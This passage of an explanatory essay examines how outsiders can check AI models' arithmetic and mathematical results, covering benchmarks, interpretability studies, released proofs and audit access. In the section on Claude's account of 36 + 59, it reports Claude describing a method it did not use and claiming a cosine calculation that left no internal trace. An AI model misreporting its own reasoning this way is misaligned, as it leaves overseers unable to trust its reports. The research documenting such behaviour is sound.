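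The smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B scored slightly higher, at 60.8 per cent, but showed the odd-even pattern much less strongly, so models with similar scores can use different methods. Llama and Gemma models of similar size did not show the pattern at all, though they got so few problems right that they may have been close to guessing.

Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, applied the same approach to closed models from 2025. They set 100 random additions at every length from 1 to 100 digits and asked for just the answer. Every model that worked without code became less accurate as the numbers got longer. Most mistakes were of two kinds. In some, the model added the numbers as if one had shifted sideways, so that 555,555 + 123,456 came out as something like 5,679,006. In others, it carried a one from a column that added up to 9, or failed to carry from a column that added up to 10.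 These two kinds made up 92.4 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's mistakes, 87.9 per cent of Claude Opus 4.1's and 62.9 per cent of GPT-5's.

The carrying errors may have a different cause from a schoolchild's, although they look similar. A model that only estimates whether a column is large enough to carry would make mistakes at 9 and 10, where someone who adds each column exactly has no special reason to make them. Bie and colleagues also found that in several models these errors occurred almost independently, with about the same probability at each borderline column. If there are n such columns and the error probability is p, the chance of a right answer is (1 − p)ⁿ. Accuracy in these models declined steadily with length although their method was probably approximate, so a decline of the expected shape does not prove that a procedure is exact.

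### Ruling out a calculator

None of the steps so far rules out the use of a calculator, which can handle new numbers, long numbers and either order. Kreitner and colleagues told every model not to use one and checked that the reasoning they could see was consistent with this. But they could not be sure that closed models such as GPT-5 had complied, and said that readers should treat those models' scores as upper limits.

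Scores and token counts provide some indirect evidence that GPT-5 did not use a calculator. If it had used one at both settings, it would not have scored 14.2 per cent at the lower setting, and it would hardly have needed 8,749 tokens for one product at the higher setting. But a provider could connect the calculator only at the higher setting, and outsiders cannot read all the hidden tokens to check what the model did.

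Mistakes don't prove that a model calculated without running code. Bie and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and let it run code. It did much better on long sums than without code, but it still made errors when it didn't run code or miscopied the result.

The only sure way to rule out the use of a calculator is to run the model on a computer where it has no access to one. Anyone with enough hardware can do this with an open-weight model, but only the provider can do it with a closed model.

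### Twenty-digit products in October 2026

Models from late 2026 do far better than those in most of these studies. In *Sketchpad*, Mohsenvand (2026) gave random multiplications and additions to GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon and several open-weight models on 31 October. He fixed the comparison and the scoring rule in advance, set reasoning to high and allowed most models 32,768 tokens per problem. The table shows the results for the 20 multiplications of twenty-digit numbers.

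| Model | Right | Ran out of tokens | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (open-weight) | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral-Large-4 (open-weight) | 7 | 13 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 31B (open-weight) | 5 | 0 | 15 |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | 2 | 18 | 0 |

The first four models also got all 100 products of shorter numbers right. Stored answers cannot explain these results, and partial rules are very unlikely to get all 39 or 40 digits right 20 times in a row. GLM-5.3 and Gemma have similarly low scores for different reasons. GLM-5.3 was right whenever it finished, so its failures reflect the token limit more than its method. Gemma always finished but was usually wrong.

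Twenty problems are too few to support a claim of 99 per cent reliability, because a model that gets all 20 right could still have an error rate as high as 14 per cent on problems of this length. Even the best models make mistakes in addition. On 20 sums of 1,000-digit numbers, GPT-6.1 Sol got 19 right, Claude Opus 5.5 got 17 and Gemini 4 Argon got 9, though Gemini ran out of tokens on eight. The wrong answers from GPT and Claude were complete and looked just like correct ones.

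Mohsenvand gives the reasoning settings and token limits but doesn't mention tools. He ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro through an online service, but its weights are public, so others can repeat the test offline. If it still multiplies twenty-digit numbers there, a hidden calculator isn't needed to explain the same success in closed models, though they may still have used one.

Testing the model on more problems would narrow the range of possible error rates but never show that the rate is zero. Mohsenvand proved that if each step of a model's working can depend on all the earlier steps, as in ordinary written reasoning, no finite test can guarantee that the model will be right on longer problems. This is a version of Moore's result about sealed machines.

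He avoided the difficulty by restricting the model's input. His system, Sketchpad, uses a small open-weight model that he fine-tuned to do arithmetic on a worksheet. At each step, the model receives only three cells and returns results such as a digit, a carry and the next operation. Ordinary software writes these down and moves on to the next cells. There are only 2,446 possible inputs, and in a check the model handled every one correctly. As long as the software is correct and the model runs as it did in the check, the system's sums and products are exact for numbers of any length. This guarantee covers the model and software together; on its own, the original small model solved only 23 of the 220 problems in the October test. Outsiders cannot obtain such a guarantee for GPT-6.1 Sol, because they do not control its input at each step.

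## What has looking inside models shown about how they do arithmetic?

DeepSeek-V4-Pro's correct twenty-digit products do not show how it worked them out. With an open-weight model, researchers can record the values inside it as it calculates, change them and see what happens to the answer. So far they have mostly done this with smaller models and much shorter problems.

### How researchers find a mechanism

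A transformer keeps a hidden vector for every token and updates it layer by layer. In each layer, *attention heads* copy information from one token's vector to another's. A block called an *MLP* then processes each vector separately, using thousands of *neurons*. A neuron's *activation* is a number that depends on how well the vector matches a certain pattern.

Researchers look for the components that matter for a task and propose what those components compute. They then test the proposal with a *causal intervention*, which means changing an internal value and checking whether the output changes as predicted.

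A researcher can fit a simple formula, called a *probe*, that computes the answer to a sum from one of the model's hidden vectors. If the probe works, the information is in the vector, but the model may not use it. A probe alone therefore shows only a correlation. Similarly, a speedometer tracks a car's speed closely, but moving the needle by hand doesn't make the car go faster.

The usual intervention is *activation patching*. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, used it on pairs of problems such as 226 − 68 (answer 158) and 21 + 17 (answer 38). They recorded the model's activations on the second problem, ran the first, and replaced the output of one component with its recorded value. If 38 becomes more likely and 158 less likely, the component matters. They measured its effect as

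E = ½ [ (P\*(38) − P(38)) / P(38) + (P(158) − P\*(158)) / P\*(158) ],

where P is a probability before the change and P\* the probability after it.

The components with the largest effects form a *circuit*. To test whether the circuit was enough by itself, the researchers replaced everything outside it with average values. In Meta's Llama 3 8B, the circuit retained 96 per cent of the full model's performance. That figure is based on the logit of the right answer, on problems the model had already solved, and is not the share of problems the circuit got right.

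### Addition on a clock face

The most complete explanation so far is of a tiny one-layer transformer, which Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. Adding hours on a clock works the same way, with 12 in place of 113. Each hour is a turn of 30 degrees, so five hours after nine o'clock is 270 + 150 = 420 degrees, which is the same position as 60 degrees, or two o'clock.

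The network represents each number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number that sets the frequency. It then combines the two numbers in accordance with the identities

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb),
sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb).

This gives the model the angle of the sum. For every possible answer c, the model computes cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

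A single frequency does not separate the right answer well from wrong ones. At k = 14, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, while the right answer scores 1. The network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and at k = 35 the same wrong answer scores −0.99. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 in total and this wrong one about 1.4.

Nanda and colleagues measured the network's error, called its loss, after removing parts of its output. Removing any of the five frequencies raised the loss sharply, so the network needed all of them. Removing everything else cut the loss by 70 per cent, which shows that the network needed no other frequencies.

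Right answers alone were not enough to identify the mechanism, because the network answered its training pairs correctly first from memory and later by rotation. The researchers trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. After about 1,400 passes through this data, it had memorised the answers but failed on other pairs. Over the next 8,000 passes, the rotation mechanism developed while the loss on both sets of pairs stayed flat. The network began to succeed on the other pairs only after that.

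Another network may do the same task differently. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites an experiment in which changing the training settings produced a qualitatively different mechanism for the same kind of addition.

Researchers can also miss an orderly mechanism because they analyse it with the wrong mathematics. In small networks that multiply and take the remainder after division by a prime, they found a dense mixture of frequencies and suspected a less interpretable method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traced the mixture to a mathematical tool that suits addition but not multiplication. A tool designed for multiplication revealed a simple pattern, in which the network turned multiplication into addition by using *discrete logarithms*, the exponents needed to write each number as a power of one base. For example, with remainders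 after division by 7, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so adding the exponents gives 2 × 6 as 3⁵, which leaves 5.

### Three descriptions of addition in larger models

Nikankin and colleagues studied four language models trained on ordinary text: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, and Llama 3 in its 8B and 70B versions. They used arithmetic problems in which each number and answer was a single token, which for Llama 3 8B meant numbers up to 1,000. In the middle and later layers, only about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 per cent, were needed to solve these problems.

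Many of these neurons followed simple rules. One neuron was active when the result of a subtraction lay between 150 and 180, and it raised the logits of the numbers in that range. Identifying an exact answer such as 158 takes several rules of this kind. Suppose one rule boosts numbers from 150 to 180, another boosts numbers ending in 8, and a third boosts numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158 fits all three. The researchers called such a collection a "bag of heuristics".

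The researchers sorted 91 per cent of the most important neurons by type of rule, though a neuron's activity had to overlap only 60 per cent with a rule to count. They then switched off the neurons for one type at a time. Accuracy on problems covered by that type fell from 95 per cent by an average of 29 percentage points, more than on other problems. The model therefore relied on the rules, but often still answered correctly with one type switched off.

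Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, examined two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with Llama 3.1 8B, and described something much more orderly. They used all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, of which GPT-J got 80.5 per cent right and Llama 98.0 per cent. The hidden vector for a number a lay close to a generalised *helix*, a straight line combined with circles of periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100:

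h(a) ≈ C [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for each T],

where C is a matrix that the researchers fitted. The position on the circle of period 10 gives the last digit, and the position on the circle of period 2 shows whether the number is even.

To test whether GPT-J used the helix, the researchers gave it a problem with the wrong first number and patched in only the fitted helix for the right number. This raised the logit of the right answer by 7.2, compared with 8.3 for the real hidden vector and 3.1 for a polynomial curve. They concluded that the models add by rotation, much as the small network does. In GPT-J, attention heads move the two helices to the final token, MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix of the sum, and later layers read off the answer.

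However, they could not isolate the step that turns two helices into one, and they accept that rotation may be only one of several methods the models use. The helix also explained less about multiplication. When GPT-J multiplied by 1.5, patching in the helix had about two thirds of the effect of the real vector.

Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, gave a third description, in which separate groups of neurons produce the units, tens and hundreds. While a model computed 347 + 231 = 578, they replaced the activations of the units group with those from 261 + 512 = 773. Only the last digit of the answer changed, giving 573. Across two Llama 3 models and OLMo 2 7B, such swaps produced exactly the intended answer in 7.5 to 68.5 per cent of cases, depending on the model, the operation and the digit. The groups influence their digits but do not fully control them.

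Most of these problems involved no carrying. In a separate test, the researchers took the units activations from 347 + 415 = 762, where 7 + 5 carries a one, and put them into 347 + 231 = 578. This raised the probability of 572 much more than that of 582, so the carry seems to depend on something outside the units group.

These descriptions may largely be of the same mechanism. For example, a neuron that responds to even sums is one of the heuristics, but it could also belong to the units group and get its information from the helix's circle of period 2. In a small sample of neurons, Baeumel and colleagues found a rule for even results in the units group and one for results from 900 to 999 in the hundreds group. They suggest that heuristics may be fragments of digit circuits, whereas Nikankin and colleagues regard periodic features as part of a more complex mechanism. The interventions show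 that all these components affect the answer, but not which description is most complete.

### Numerals, words and code

If a model's score changes with the wording of a problem, the model may be using a different internal mechanism for each wording, or the same mechanism with varying success. In tests by Naganna and colleagues, Llama 3 8B solved 96.9 per cent of 2,520 multiplications written as Python code, 75.4 per cent written as symbols and 65.3 per cent written as word problems.

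The researchers identified neurons that mattered in all three forms. Switching these off soon damaged the model's performance in every form, while switching off the same number of random neurons had little effect. This is good evidence that the model uses some of the same neurons for all three.

When the model solved a problem in one form but failed it in another, they also copied these neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97 per cent of failed additions and subtractions and 80 to 85 per cent of failed multiplications. Copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost none. But the successful run had already done at least part of the calculation, so the copied activations may have supplied the answer. The experiment therefore does not show that the failed run could have calculated it.

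*Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) compared circuits for ten tasks in five open-weight models. Calculating "2 \* 1 + 3" and "two times one plus three" involved similar circuits. Spelling out the same expression without calculating it involved a different circuit. Circuits for language tasks, such as choosing "are" after "The keys on the cabinet", overlapped little with the calculation circuits and were of little use for calculation.

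These results count against the idea that a model handles a sum like any other sentence. The separation is not certain, however, because a few shared connections can have a large effect even when two circuits overlap little. The result also depends on how many connections the researchers include in a circuit. In Llama 3.1 8B, the spelling circuit could do some of the calculations. Kisako and colleagues attribute this to unnecessary connections that their cutoff included.

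### Why multiplication is hard to learn

Addition and multiplication differ in how many digits each part of the answer depends on. If aᵢ and bⱼ are the digits of two numbers, counted from the right starting at zero, then column k of their product is

tₖ = (sum of all aᵢbⱼ with i + j = k) + rₖ₋₁,
cₖ = tₖ mod 10,  rₖ = ⌊tₖ/10⌋,

where cₖ is the digit to write down, rₖ is the carry and r₋₁ = 0. For 47 × 36, the first column is 7 × 6 = 42, so the digit is 2 and the carry is 4. The next is 7 × 3 + 4 × 6 + 4 = 49, which gives 9 and another carry of 4. The last is 4 × 3 + 4 = 16, and the product is 1,692. The middle digits of a longer product depend on many pairs of digits and on all the carries before them.

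Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained small two-layer transformers to multiply four-digit numbers. One model, trained only on problems and answers, got less than 1 per cent right. Another model's training data also included the intermediate steps at first, but the researchers removed more of them at each stage until none were left. This model got 100 per cent right without writing out any steps.

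The unsuccessful network learned the three rightmost digits and the leftmost one, but never the four in between. A probe could read the column total tₖ from the hidden vectors much more accurately in the successful network. That network's first layer combined pairs of digits and stored the results at earlier tokens, and its second layer retrieved the results needed for each column.

The probe's success showed only a correlation, but it suggested a remedy. The researchers trained another network with an extra signal that rewarded it for representing the column total, and it learned to multiply perfectly without seeing the intermediate steps. This result strongly supports their explanation of the failure, because the fix was based on that explanation.

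A network of the same design as the first could multiply without writing out intermediate steps after different training, so the first network's failure does not mean that transformers cannot do this. Making the network bigger did not help in these experiments, since one with twelve layers also scored below 1 per cent. But Bai and colleagues cite a model with two billion parameters that reached 95 per cent after fine-tuning, so size may matter more than it did in their own experiments.

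*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) attributes models' difficulty with multiplication to the layout of the problem. When the problem is written on a single line, digits that belong to the same column can be far apart. The paper instead arranges the products of digits in a grid, so each step needs only nearby cells, and finds that a network with 321 parameters is then enough.

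### Claude's account of 36 + 59

These studies all used open-weight models or networks that the researchers trained themselves. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives a rare look inside a closed model, describing how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. One path through the network estimates the size of the answer, another computes the last digit exactly, and the two combine to give 95.

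The estimate can be quite rough. The last digit must be 5, because 6 + 9 = 15. If the estimate narrows the sum to ten consecutive numbers, say 88 to 97, only 95 fits. A model that adds this way should sometimes be wrong by exactly ten, when its estimate is a little too high or too low. A tester could look for such mistakes without looking inside the model, although a forgotten carry would also produce some of them.

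When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9, write down the 5 and carry the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition by imitating people's explanations, but had to find its own way to add.

A model's account of its method is therefore weak evidence of how it calculates, whether it says it followed a proper procedure or guessed. Steps written before an answer can be more informative, because the model may use them to reach it. When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64, Anthropic found internal signs of the intermediate step Claude had written, the square root of 64. But when asked for the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes claimed to have done a calculation that Anthropic found no trace of.

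Anthropic could check Claude's account of its arithmetic only because it had the model's weights. An outsider would have seen only a correct answer and a plausible but wrong explanation of how Claude reached it. Outsiders also have to take Anthropic's finding on trust, whereas anyone with suitable hardware can repeat the experiments on Llama or GPT-J.

Even Anthropic saw only a fraction of the model's computation, by its own account, and it says people need several hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of a few dozen words. In *Circuit Tracing*, one of the two papers behind the article, the researchers follow the calculation through a "replacement model", in which more readable components stand in for the MLPs. Some of the paths they find may belong to the replacement and not to Claude. Researchers can check for this by intervening in the original model. For a question about the capital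 of the state containing Dallas, Anthropic replaced Claude's internal representation of Texas with that of California, and the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento.

### Do partial rules count as arithmetic?

Nikankin and colleagues contrast a bag of heuristics with a "genuine algorithmic approach". Someone who has learned long addition can use it on numbers of any length, but a rule about results between 150 and 180 is no help with seven-digit sums. The rules were also unreliable within their own range. When Llama 3 8B got a problem wrong, it had on average more relevant neurons than when it got one right, but together they boosted the correct answer slightly less. Weak support for the right answer would not cause a complete procedure, carried out correctly, to fail.

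On the other side, partial rules differ from a list of stored answers. A rule for the last digit works on pairs of numbers the model has never seen, and combined with a good enough estimate of size, it determines the sum exactly. Some digital circuits use a related method, representing numbers by their remainders and adding those. Long multiplication, which is accepted as arithmetic, also relies on rules about single digits and a memorised times table. Rejecting a model's rules merely because people do not use them would be what Millière and Rathkopf call mechanistic chauvinism.

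There is a strong case for calling partial rules arithmetic when together they produce the right answer. Llama 3 8B correctly answered all 1,000 three-digit additions that Baeumel and colleagues gave it, so it makes little sense to say that it can't add in that range because it uses heuristics. But none of those problems involved carrying, so the result does not show that the model can do all three-digit sums, let alone longer ones. Discovering that a model uses partial rules should make us more cautious about numbers it hasn't been tested on, but its correct answers are still evidence of what it can do.

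This caution may not apply equally to every model. Nikankin and colleagues studied models that read numbers such as 226 as one token, and warn that a model reading each digit separately might work differently. Such a model could in principle use the same rule for every column, as people do, and its skill would then extend more easily to longer numbers.

### What internal evidence adds to a good test

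A tester can use a proposed mechanism to choose better problems. If separate components handle carries, she should include sums with many carries. If a network has trouble with middle digits, she should score each digit separately.

The test is still necessary because an explanation of how a model usually succeeds does not give its error rate. Nikankin et al. and Naganna et al. both identified their circuits using problems the models had answered correctly. A circuit found this way may explain nearly all of a model's successes but leave many of its failures unexplained.

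The largest language model of stated size in these experiments has 70 billion parameters, and most have fewer than 10 billion. The problems are also short. In the main experiments on addition in language models, the whole answer is a single token, and Kisako and colleagues analysed only the first token of longer answers. By contrast, GPT-5 needed thousands of tokens per problem to do well in Kreitner and colleagues' multiplication test. To explain a result like that, researchers would have to show how the model calculates each step, how it chooses the next one, and whether the final answer depends on the steps it wrote.

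## Which claims can be checked without access to the model?

Anyone can check GPT-5's multiplication with a calculator, even though nobody outside OpenAI can trace how the model computed the product. Outsiders can also check the answers to some much harder problems, and a checked answer is just as certain when it comes from a closed model.

### Answers that are easy to check

If a closed model found the factors of a large number, anyone could check them by multiplying, without access to the model. At a meeting in 1903, the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole calculated 2⁶⁷ − 1 on a blackboard, then multiplied 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287 and got the same number, 147,573,952,589,676,412,927. He later said that finding the two factors had taken him three years of Sundays, but his audience only had to follow the multiplication.

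A counterexample can be just as easy to check. A *polynomial map* takes a few numbers and computes new ones from them by addition, subtraction and multiplication. Its *Jacobian determinant*, calculated from the map's derivatives, measures how much the map stretches space around each point. Where it isn't zero, points very close together end up in different places. The Jacobian conjecture, as stated in Terence Tao's blog post *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), held that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the map has a polynomial inverse, so no two points could end up in the same place.

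In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced in a casual social media post that he had used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample, as Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* recounts. The map turns (x, y, z) into (u, v, w):

u = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy),
v = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy),
w = 2x − 3x²y − x³z.

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, which takes about a page of algebra to confirm. But the map has no inverse, because it sends both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0). At the second point, 1 + xy is −1/2, so the first output coordinate, u, is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4. The other two output coordinates are zero.

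Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution* gives a short program that does the whole check. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) confirmed the result with Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

None of these checks relied on Claude's own statements, which would have been unreliable. A couple of days after the announcement, Cook (*Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, 2026) asked Claude what mathematicians had believed before the counterexample. Claude replied that nobody had found a counterexample, presumably because its training data predated the news.

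The checks also do not show who did the work, because the algebra would be the same whether Claude had done nearly all of it or very little. According to Ramos and colleagues, the announcement credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude with work leading to the map.

### Proofs that a program can check

Most theorems cannot be confirmed by working out a few numbers. Their proofs may run to hundreds of pages and take experts months to read. *Lean* is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The author writes the theorem and every step of its proof in Lean, and a small program called the *kernel* checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. The kernel applies the same rules no matter who wrote the proof.

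Readers still need to check that the proof assumes no extra axioms and doesn't contain the word "sorry", which marks a gap in Lean. They also need to check that the formal statement means what the paper claims, because a small mistake in a definition can turn a hard theorem into an easy one. Comparing the two takes much less work than reading the proof. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes a release whose files list twelve main results and the axioms each one uses, so a reader can check twelve statements instead of 249 pages.

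A statement can be short even when its proof is long. In October 2026, OpenAI published a model's 199-page proof that no zero of the Riemann zeta function has a real part above 7/8. These zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) points out that the Lean statement of the result is nine lines long and uses the definition of the zeta function from Lean's standard mathematical library, which leaves little room for rigging the statement.

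A proof can pass formal verification before anyone understands it. Partly for that reason, Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that formal proof supplement existing mathematical practice rather than replace it.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October, OpenAI posted the zeta function proof in a release of 722 manuscripts that an unreleased model had written on 372 open problems. OpenAI said it had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026). Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI counted 63 per cent of the 372 as fully solved and another 27 per cent as solved in special cases.

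By Leech and colleagues' count, 42 per cent of the results had a complete Lean proof four days after the release. In November the Xena Project, which promotes formal proof, said that about 45 per cent of papers had checkable code.

The other manuscripts need expert readers. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error broke an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on, so OpenAI withdrew all three within a day. Lean catches errors of this kind. Another 14 manuscripts needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal in advanced mathematics.

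The table separates the theorems from other claims about the release.

| Claim | What OpenAI published | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The theorems are true | The manuscripts, with Lean proofs for fewer than half | The Lean kernel, or experts who read the proofs |
| The model makes progress on about one problem in eleven | The number of problems it tried | A list of problems fixed in advance, with every outcome |
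| People gave it little help | Ten prompts and ten summaries of its reasoning | Complete logs |
| The ideas are new | The manuscripts, but no training data | A search of the literature and the training data |
| An average result took about three hours of computing on ChatGPT Pro | That estimate | Computing records that include the failures |

Outsiders could not run the model, so they have only OpenAI's word that it produced the proofs. It is very unlikely that people secretly solved hundreds of open problems and credited the model, but they may have contributed to particular results. A checked proof therefore shows only that the whole process, including any people, software and repeated attempts, produced that result at least once.

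### How often, and at what cost?

A success rate can't be calculated without knowing how many problems were tried. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published around the start of August, presents solutions to ten problems that had seen no progress for at least a decade. OpenAI said each solution cost less than $2,000 at the prices of an existing model. Willison (2026) noted that the company didn't say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them. The success rate would be 100 per cent if OpenAI had tried only these ten problems, but 5 per cent if it had tried 200. At $2,000 per attempt, 200 attempts would bring the cost of each solution to $40,000.

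In October, OpenAI reported progress on 372 of 4,000 problems, or 9.3 per cent. The model fully solved 63 per cent of those 372, which is about 234 problems, or 5.9 per cent of the 4,000. Leech and colleagues note that an earlier announcement had put the rate at 45 per cent. The lower rate doesn't necessarily mean the model got worse, because the rate also depends on how hard the problems are, and OpenAI chose them.

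The hours per result should also account for failed attempts. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports three hours for the average result. If each of the 4,000 attempts had used that much, the total would be 12,000 hours, or about 32 hours for every problem with a published result. The failed attempts may have used more or less than three hours each.

A low success rate matters less when answers are easy to check. A mathematician can let a model try a problem many times, use Lean to discard the failures, and keep one correct proof.

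### How much did people help?

*OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, most of the October results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. But that prompt could have given the model a lot of help. "Decide whether this conjecture is true" gives little, whereas "look for a counterexample in three variables" indicates which answer to expect and where to look.

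The day after the release, Marcus (2026) objected in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* that nobody outside OpenAI knew the system's procedure, architecture, training or failure rate. For example, the model might have written each proof in one go, or revised it repeatedly after Lean rejected it. He concluded that the system could be a step towards general intelligence or a clever use of Lean with no value outside mathematics. His point about the failure rate is too strong, since OpenAI had published the number of problems it tried. But outsiders cannot work out the procedure, architecture or training from the theorems, because different procedures could have produced the same proofs.

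An earlier test shows how a claim of autonomy can fail for lack of records. First Proof, a challenge from early 2026, consisted of ten research problems whose solutions the organisers had never published, so models could not have seen them in training. The rules barred human help. The Stack, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI believed its model might have solved five, but that researchers had prompted the model along the way and had not kept clear transcripts. OpenAI later described a technique that it said would give similar results without human help, but it had tested the technique on only one of the proofs.

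OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) confirms that the model tried all ten problems, so the denominator of its success rate is known. Experts can also judge the proofs. But without transcripts, nobody can tell what the researchers contributed, even if all five proofs are right.

In September, AGMAI, an independent advisory group of mathematicians, asked companies to publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost for each result (*Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics*, 2026). It also asked them to disclose how they chose the problems and how many others of comparable difficulty the model failed to solve. OpenAI drew on this advice in October, but published the prompts and reasoning summaries for only ten results. To support a claim of autonomy, a company would also need to keep complete logs, including those of failed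 runs, and let outside evaluators inspect them.

### What had the model read?

Open problems offer better protection against contamination than most benchmarks because there is no finished solution to copy. A model may still build on ideas from earlier papers, as people do. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026) reports a dispute over whether OpenAI had properly credited the human work behind its August results. OpenAI said it took responsibility for the results' correctness, met the standards expected of human mathematicians, and would make small updates that week. Missing credit can make the model seem more original than it was, though it does not affect whether a theorem is true.

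This question was harder to answer for a biology claim Anthropic made in September 2026. The company reported that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found an enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists have adapted for editing genes. Hunt (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as his team's unpublished work. The team had shared that work with Claude while using the model for research. Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had given the agents more guidance than the company suggested.

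The Irish Times (2026), in *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, reports Anthropic's reply that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team had no access to them.

The match between the two findings does not settle the dispute, because two groups that search similar data for similar patterns can make the same discovery independently. Repeating a mistake or an unusual name from the Copenhagen team's notes would have been stronger evidence that the agents had drawn on a leak. Records of Claude's training data could show whether the notes were in it, and the agents' instructions could show how far people had narrowed the search.

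Biologists can check the scientific claim without any of these records by looking for the pattern in DNA data and testing the enzymes in a laboratory. In early October, the system's function was still unknown. A successful laboratory test would show that the system exists and works, but not whether Claude found it without human guidance, because that depends on what happened inside Anthropic.

### Studying the products people use

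Researchers can also learn from a closed model when the product itself is their subject. Michaelov and colleagues, who accept closed models for existence proofs and checkable solutions, also accept them for studying how AI affects people and society. Hundreds of millions of people use these products with whatever hidden instructions and filters the provider has added, so a study of users' experience would be less realistic without them. Researchers used Google Translate in the same way, for example to study gender bias in its translations.

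Medical researchers asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging. Its answers referred to retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in only three, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. One answer that refers to a retracted paper is enough to show that the product could pass on retracted research to a user, and a company may want to fix that whatever the cause.

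The study is much weaker evidence of how often this happens. Even if the 21 papers had been a random sample of retracted imaging papers, five cases would be compatible with a true rate from about 8 to 47 per cent. Users also ask different questions from researchers, so estimating the rate in ordinary use would require a sample of real conversations.

The researchers also can't assume that the result holds for another company's chatbot, for a later version of ChatGPT, or for GPT-4o without the surrounding software. It may not even hold for every user of the same product on the same day. Michaelov and colleagues note that some products adapt their answers to a person's earlier conversations, so a researcher with a new account and a doctor who has used the product for a year may see different answers.

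## What can outside evaluators establish with deeper access?

Only OpenAI knows whether GPT-5 used a calculator when it multiplied 15-digit numbers, and only Anthropic can look up whether the Copenhagen team's notes were in Claude's training data. A company can let outsiders check such things by giving them more access than its customers have. Several companies have started to do this, mostly with organisations that test models for dangerous abilities or deceptive behaviour. The same access would also help outsiders test abilities such as multiplication.

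### Where queries fall short

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) begins with *black-box access*, where an auditor, like an ordinary customer, can only send inputs and read outputs. Besides the problems of hidden filters and patched test questions, the paper points out that auditors have to pick the inputs they think matter and may miss rare failures.

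No finite test can rule out such failures without further assumptions, but Casper and colleagues think that looking inside a model can help. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model adapts its answers to please liberal or conservative users. She can only try examples if she is limited to queries, but if she can see the numbers the model computes internally, she can train a classifier to tell from them which kind of user is asking. If the classifier fails, the model may not hold that information, in which case it can't use it to adapt its answers. The classifier may also have been too simple to find the information, and Casper and colleagues accept that such methods are still imperfect.

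*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit should include queries at a minimum. Queries work on any kind of model, and the answers show how the system would behave in practice, which measurements on the weights alone may not. An auditor needs little more than queries and a fixed version of the model to estimate an average, such as the error rate on random multiplications. The case for deeper access is stronger for rare failures, hidden abilities and claims about how the model works internally.

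### What each kind of access adds

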